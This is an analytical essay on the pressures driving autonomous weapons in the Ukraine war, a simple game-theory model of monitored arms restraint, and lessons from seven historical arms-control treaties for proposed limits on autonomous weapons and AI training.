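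This leaves out radars, crews and the damage from drones that get through, but the direction is still clear. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026) says interceptor drones have reduced Russia's advantage in strikes since January.

Attackers can be expected to respond by sending more drones. Russia has reportedly ordered more than 87,000 loitering munitions for 2026, about 240 a day. Launching three interceptors at each would take over 700 flights a day, often at night and at short notice, which is a good reason to automate. Cost pressure is therefore strongest for these interceptors, but they also raise the weakest humanitarian objection because they attack machines with nobody on board. Even the ICRC's proposed treaty would let them do so without human approval.

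### The race in numbers

Two rivals may both field autonomous weapons even though both would be better off without them. Suppose that each decides whether to restrain itself or to field the weapons, and that the outcomes have these invented values, with A's value first:

| | B restrains itself | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fields** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Fielding the weapons gets A 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if B fields them too. B reasons the same way, so both field them and get 2, although both could have had 3 by restraining themselves.

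An agreement with monitoring changes the calculation. Let *d* be the probability that B detects A's cheating in time to field weapons of its own, which leaves A with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth, on average:

2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d*

Cheating is worth more than 3, the value to A of keeping its word, only when the chance of detection, *d*, is below one half. A therefore cheats when the chance is 30 percent, because cheating is then worth 3.4, but keeps its word when the chance is 70 percent and cheating is worth only 2.6.

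Detection above one half is still not enough if A expects B to cheat. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B keeps the agreement, and suppose that A can detect B's cheating equally well. Restraint is worth 3*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*) to A, and fielding is worth (4 − 2*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when:

*p* > 2(1 − *d*)

A must be more than 80 percent confident in B if monitoring catches 60 percent of cheats in time, but 20 percent confidence is enough if it catches 90 percent. Good monitoring therefore partly replaces trust, but two governments that completely distrust each other will both field the weapons however good the monitoring is.

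The required detection rate depends on how useful the weapons are. If fielding alone were worth 6 instead of 4, cheating would be the better choice until *d* reached three quarters. If accidents and escalation made mutual fielding worth only 1, a *d* of one third would be enough. An agreement is therefore harder to keep when the weapons are reliable than when they are prone to accidents and escalation.

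The model's most doubtful assumption is that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. Ukraine may not, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and might fare better in a war where both armies use autonomous weapons than in one where neither does. If so, Ukraine would decline the agreement even with perfect monitoring. Two countries at peace, such as the United States and China, fit the model better.

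The model also treats fielding as a single step, although armies add functions one at a time. It has only two players, but an American decision may depend on both Russia and China. It also leaves out false alarms. If monitors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*, and the accusation starts a race, honesty is worth only 3 − *f*. A false-alarm rate of 20 percent raises the necessary *d* from 50 to 60 percent.

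### Reasons to hold back

Unreliability is the strongest restraint at present. CSIS lists sensors that fail in bad weather and software that loses fast or camouflaged targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes a drone that must fly 200 kilometres alone. If it makes an error, it may threaten friendly troops or civilians, so he expects human operators to stay involved for at least the medium term.

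Defenders can also make the software fail cheaply. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and have put up about 240 miles of netting. A human pilot might still recognize the tanks. But engineers can retrain the software with pictures of disguised tanks, so each trick probably works only for a while.

The risk of killing their own troops discourages commanders from using autonomous weapons at the front, where the two armies may hold neighbouring trenches and drive the same Soviet-made vehicles. It discourages them much less from using these weapons deep behind enemy lines, where they have no troops. Since civilians live mostly behind the lines, military self-interest does least to prevent the autonomous attacks that endanger them most.

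Fear of escalation does little to restrain the use of autonomous weapons in a war that is already intense. It should matter more in the Taiwan Strait, where a mistaken attack could start a war that neither government wanted. Shugart's proposed rules for encounters between uncrewed craft depend on that fear.

The possible spread of these weapons to armed groups gives governments another reason for caution. According to the same CSIS report on Russian drones, the Molniya grew out of "garage"-level experiments by civilian engineers and volunteers, which suggests that a well-organised militia could do similar work. Anyone who finds an unexploded drone can also study its technology, as Russian intelligence did with a damaged Bumblebee. CSIS found that rivals can copy hardware within weeks and that encryption delays them much longer, but the Russians had not encrypted the computer in Zaporizhzhia.

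The risk that armed groups will acquire autonomous weapons is unlikely to restrain any single army, because the army gets the whole military benefit of a new weapon at once, while the risk comes later and falls on many countries. No terrorist group carried out any of the claimed autonomous attacks since 2020. If one carried out such an attack, governments might quickly become more interested in limiting transfers, and perhaps in banning weapons that target people.

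Sources at the New Scientist briefing said that Ukraine's government forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. Since the same government buys terminal guidance, the rule presumably concerns the decision to attack, which the defence ministry says a person always makes. Ukraine has so far kept the rule while fighting for its survival, but Kokhanovsky said that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax it.

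### Signs that the pressure is easing

Demand for terminal guidance will not ease soon. At present prices, a module is worth buying if it raises the hit rate by at least a quarter, and jamming or deception would have to defeat most of today's software to push the gain below that. Changes in how targets are chosen would be a better sign that the pressure is easing.

Ukraine's rule against letting machines select targets is the easiest indicator to watch. If Ukraine keeps the rule after officials finish talks with manufacturers, the army that most needs autonomy will have judged that it can do without machine target selection. If Ukraine drops it, other countries will find their own restraint harder to defend. Purchase contracts would be nearly as informative, because an army that pays extra for modules that cannot attack without an operator's confirmation is giving up some capability to keep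 human control.

The share of drones controlled through fibre-optic cable is also a useful measure, if it is counted properly. A rising share at longer ranges would mean that armies had found a way to keep pilots in control despite jamming. Armies could also publish combat results for drones that choose their own targets and for drones that have only terminal guidance. If the results differed only slightly, much of the military case for letting drones choose targets would disappear.

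A ceasefire in Ukraine would help separate the military pressure from the economic pressure, because jamming, losses and the shortage of pilots would no longer be daily problems, while the factories, investors and battlefield data would remain. A fall in orders for weapons that choose their own targets would show that the war had been driving them. If orders kept growing, a peace agreement would not be enough to slow the arms race, and governments would also have to deal with the companies and with their own fear of one another.

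## Have states kept limits on useful weapons?

Governments have promised to give up useful weapons before, and some of those promises came under pressure like that in Ukraine. Campaigners for a treaty usually cite the ban on landmines, while a sceptic would cite the submarine rules of the 1930s. The seven cases below include both, and several limits that worked for some states but failed for others.

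### Submarines and poison gas

German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, many without warning. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 therefore required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The rule was clear, and Germany accepted it in 1936. It hardly needed inspectors, because survivors could report violations.

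But obeying the rule meant surfacing, which took away the submarine's main advantage, concealment. A captain who surfaced to stop a ship might find that it carried a gun or had radioed for help, and he had no room for its passengers. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany then lifted its restrictions step by step, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

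Limits on poison gas lasted better. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but not its possession. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not retaliate with gas. Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks throughout the Second World War but did not use them against one another's troops. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the protocol does, since the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Gas masks had also made the weapon less useful, though Iraq used it on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s.

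The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and set up an organisation to inspect stores and chemical plants. The convention's members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the inspectors could only destroy what it declared. The organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept dropping sarin and chlorine.

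### Germs and blinding lasers

Most armies found biological weapons easy to renounce because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, three years before the 1972 convention banned such weapons. The convention allows research for peaceful and protective purposes, so whether work is legal depends on its intent, and there are no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

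The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also defines the banned weapon by its purpose, since it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Lasers that dazzle or measure distances remain legal, although they can also damage eyes. The protocol has held for three decades without inspections, and the main military powers have joined. States adopted it when a few countries had prototypes but no army relied on them. Complying has also been easy, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him.

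### A missile treaty with inspectors

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These valuable weapons could reach European cities within minutes. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each kept inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants. Giving the missiles up was easier because both sides kept similar ones on ships and aircraft.

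Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and in November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

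### Five exits from the mine ban

Anti-personnel mines are cheap and slow infantry, but they keep killing civilians long after a war ends. The 1997 treaty bans their use, production, storage and transfer. Parties report on their stocks every year and can ask one another for clarification, but campaigners do most of the checking. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, counted 166 parties. The United States, Russia, China and India were not among them.

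No state left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 25 years. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states argued that the security situation had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes.

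Their own armed forces had recently been less keen to withdraw. ICBL-CMC point out that the Latvian army advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and that its commander said far more efficient weapons were available. As late as December 2024, Estonia's commander saw no need to leave. The Finnish forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. The mines had hardly changed by spring 2025, so the governments were probably responding more to fear of Russia, and perhaps to one another, than to new evidence about the weapon.

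Polish politicians did cite evidence. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports that the lawmaker Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska said Ukraine had used almost three million anti-personnel mines at the start of the invasion and that they had significantly delayed the Russians. Her figure needs better support. Ukraine was a party to the treaty, so use on that scale would have been an enormous violation, and ICBL-CMC report only growing signs of Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, on an unclear scale.

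The treaty also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early, because a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing state is at war. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that the Russian invasion was a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can release a state from a treaty. The other parties replied that members cannot suspend this treaty (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Ukraine has continued to make and use the mines, including some dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

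The departing states faced only mild diplomatic consequences. At their December 2025 meeting, the parties expressed "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Lebanon has joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

### Did the ban change countries outside it?

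The United States is the best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty restrained countries that didn't join it. For decades it made no new anti-personnel mines and hardly used any, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and it paid more than any other country to clear them. Egypt, Israel and Nepal also stopped production without joining the treaty. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and as many as 40 have stopped.

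The treaty does not fully explain American restraint. The United States suspended mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the public campaign against mines may have caused both the treaty and the restraint. The restraint was also easy to reverse. President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on American use. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the campaigners' 2026 report, which says American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. Nobody has confirmed this, and the treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines.

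Stigma had no visible effect on Russia or Myanmar, which have used mines extensively. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, account for half of the 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, by the figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). (Many of the Syrian victims were returning to land that somebody had mined years earlier.)

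Votes at the United Nations are a poor guide to how states will act. In December 2024, 173 states backed the annual resolution supporting the mine ban treaty, and only Russia opposed it. The five states that have since left the treaty had regularly voted for the resolution. The 163 votes for negotiations on autonomous weapons may also be a poor guide to what those states will do.

### Cluster munitions

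A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, which makes it effective against troops and vehicles. Many of the bombs do not explode until somebody touches them. The 2008 treaty banning these weapons has 112 parties. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and engage a single target, so the negotiators treated a limited form of autonomy as a safeguard.

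No party to the ban on cluster munitions is known to have used them since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* reports that 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions. This record looks better than that of the mine ban, but the parties have faced less pressure to break the ban. Russia and Ukraine never joined, and both use cluster munitions. Ukraine did join the mine ban and broke it once it was fighting for survival.

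Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. It cited changed conditions and its defence needs, according to a report from the Russian agency TASS relayed by the Belarusian channel CTV. Among states outside the treaty, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar have recently used cluster munitions. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports evidence of new Israeli production. Russia maintains that the weapons are lawful and that only improper use causes harm, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. American and Russian diplomats make much the same argument about autonomous weapons.

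### Which features go with lasting restraint?

| Limit | Military value | Line | Checking | Outside | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | High | Clear | None, but violations were visible | Few naval powers | Collapsed from 1939 |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Moderate, lower against troops with masks | Clear for use, harder for civil chemicals | Inspections since 1997 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Held between equals, failed against weaker opponents |
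| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for most armies | Vague | No routine inspections | Israel and a few others | Secret Soviet programme |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | High, but with substitutes | Clear | Intensive until 2001 | China | Ended in 2019 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Depends on design | None | Iran, North Korea | Held, with little pressure |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | Fairly clear | Reports and campaigners | United States, Russia, China, India | Five exits, violations by Ukraine |
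| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High for large land wars | Clear, with technical exemptions | Reports and campaigners | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine | One exit, no known use by parties |

States tend to keep a limit while they believe they can fight without the weapon. The mine ban is the best comparison, because every member had the same rules, checks and campaigners. The five members that left all border Russia. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so the threat alone does not explain why states left.

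A clear line helps but is not enough, as the submarine rules show. Limits with stricter inspections have not always lasted longer. The missile treaty had the most intrusive inspections but ended, while the laser protocol has none and is still in force. Inspections matter most when a state wants the banned weapon and can hide it, as the Soviet biological programme showed.

The threat of retaliation protected the gas ban in Europe, where each side could recognise a gas attack and answer it. It did not protect Ethiopia, which could not retaliate when Italy used gas. States outside a treaty weaken it mainly when a member expects to fight them. Finland left the mine ban because Russia had not joined, but it has stayed in the chemical weapons convention even though Egypt is not a member.

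### How far seven cases can be trusted

These seven cases don't show the separate effects of military value, clarity and inspection, because the three factors vary together. Blinding lasers had little military value and were banned early, so either could explain why the protocol held. The table also omits weapons that states never managed to limit, such as bombers between the wars, and those were probably the weapons they wanted most.

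Whether a treaty counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The missile treaty would have counted as a lasting success in 2010, and the mine ban in 2020. The assessment of the cluster munitions treaty may also change once a member fights a large war.

None of the seven weapons was defined mainly by its software, so no army could turn a legal missile into a banned one with a software update. Inspectors could look for a physical object, or victims could report an attack.

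### A ban on systems that target people

The ICRC's proposed ban most resembles the mine ban, since a mine also attacks whoever sets it off. If autonomous weapons that target people add little to what armies already have, as Scharre believes, the laser protocol is an encouraging precedent. Armies could use piloted drones instead, as they could use rifles instead of lasers. But soldiers are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, and if software could hunt them much better than pilots can, the submarine rules would be a closer precedent.

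The comparison with mines is weakest on evidence of violations. When Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines in 2025, it showed photographs of the mines, and a British expert judged from their condition that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia denied the charge, but outsiders had evidence to examine. Drone wreckage may show a missing antenna, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but it usually will not show whether a person approved the target.

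Campaigners reply that a ban can do good without stopping everyone. Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and The National quotes Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against mines, as saying that the recent setbacks "do not define the treaty". She has a point, but much of the benefit came from removing weapons that would have lain in fields for decades. Drones don't usually stay in place that long, so the benefit of banning them would have to come mainly from changing what armies do in battle.

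### Human control of every attack

The submarine rules are an uncomfortable precedent for a rule requiring human control of all attacks. Both leave the weapon legal but restrict how states use it, and both may hinder its user most when the weapon is most useful. A submarine had to surface, and a drone would have to keep its radio link or give up the attack.

Supporters can answer that requiring human approval usually hinders an attack much less than requiring submarines to surface did. An operator can confirm a target in seconds, and fibre-optic cable keeps many pilots connected to their drones despite jamming. Ukraine has so far kept a person in the decision to attack, even though it broke the mine ban in the same war. This is the best evidence for the approval rule, although officials are discussing whether to relax it.

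Violations of a rule requiring human approval for attacks are also harder to recognize than violations of the submarine rules or the ban on gas. Everyone knew when a submarine had sunk a liner, and soldiers knew when they had been gassed. An army may wrongly suspect its enemy of attacking without human approval, and may abandon the rule in response.

### A cap on AI training

The missile treaty is the nearest precedent for a cap on AI training, because it combined a numerical limit with inspections and began with the two leading powers. It shows that rivals can give up valuable weapons and let foreign inspectors in, but also that a country outside a two-party deal can undermine it. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted, the next country would catch up within a couple of years, so they want the limits to apply everywhere.

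The comparison between the missile treaty and the computation cap fails in two ways. The treaty left both sides with substitutes, while the cap would forbid a technology with large civil benefits and no obvious replacement. The treaty's 500-kilometre threshold also did not loosen over time, whereas better training methods let developers do more each year with the same computation. Biological weapons are a closer match for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft, since permitted and forbidden work can look alike in a laboratory. That precedent is discouraging, though large training runs are easier to detect than anthrax production.

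Supporters of a cap rely on fear to persuade governments to accept it. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections, which were unprecedentedly intrusive at the time, because they believed a nuclear war would be unacceptable. If they came to see advanced AI the same way, they might accept similar inspections. But nuclear-armed states kept their own weapons under those arrangements, while the cap would bind the leading AI powers.

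Finke also assumes that the great powers would obey a cap mainly to protect their reputations. The mild response to the five exits from the mine ban suggests that concern for reputation may not restrain them for long. In that case, however, allies were judging allies, and China would probably be less forgiving if the United States left. A government that wanted to leave might even borrow Ukraine's argument of a "fundamental change of circumstances", which Finke thinks could arise if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.
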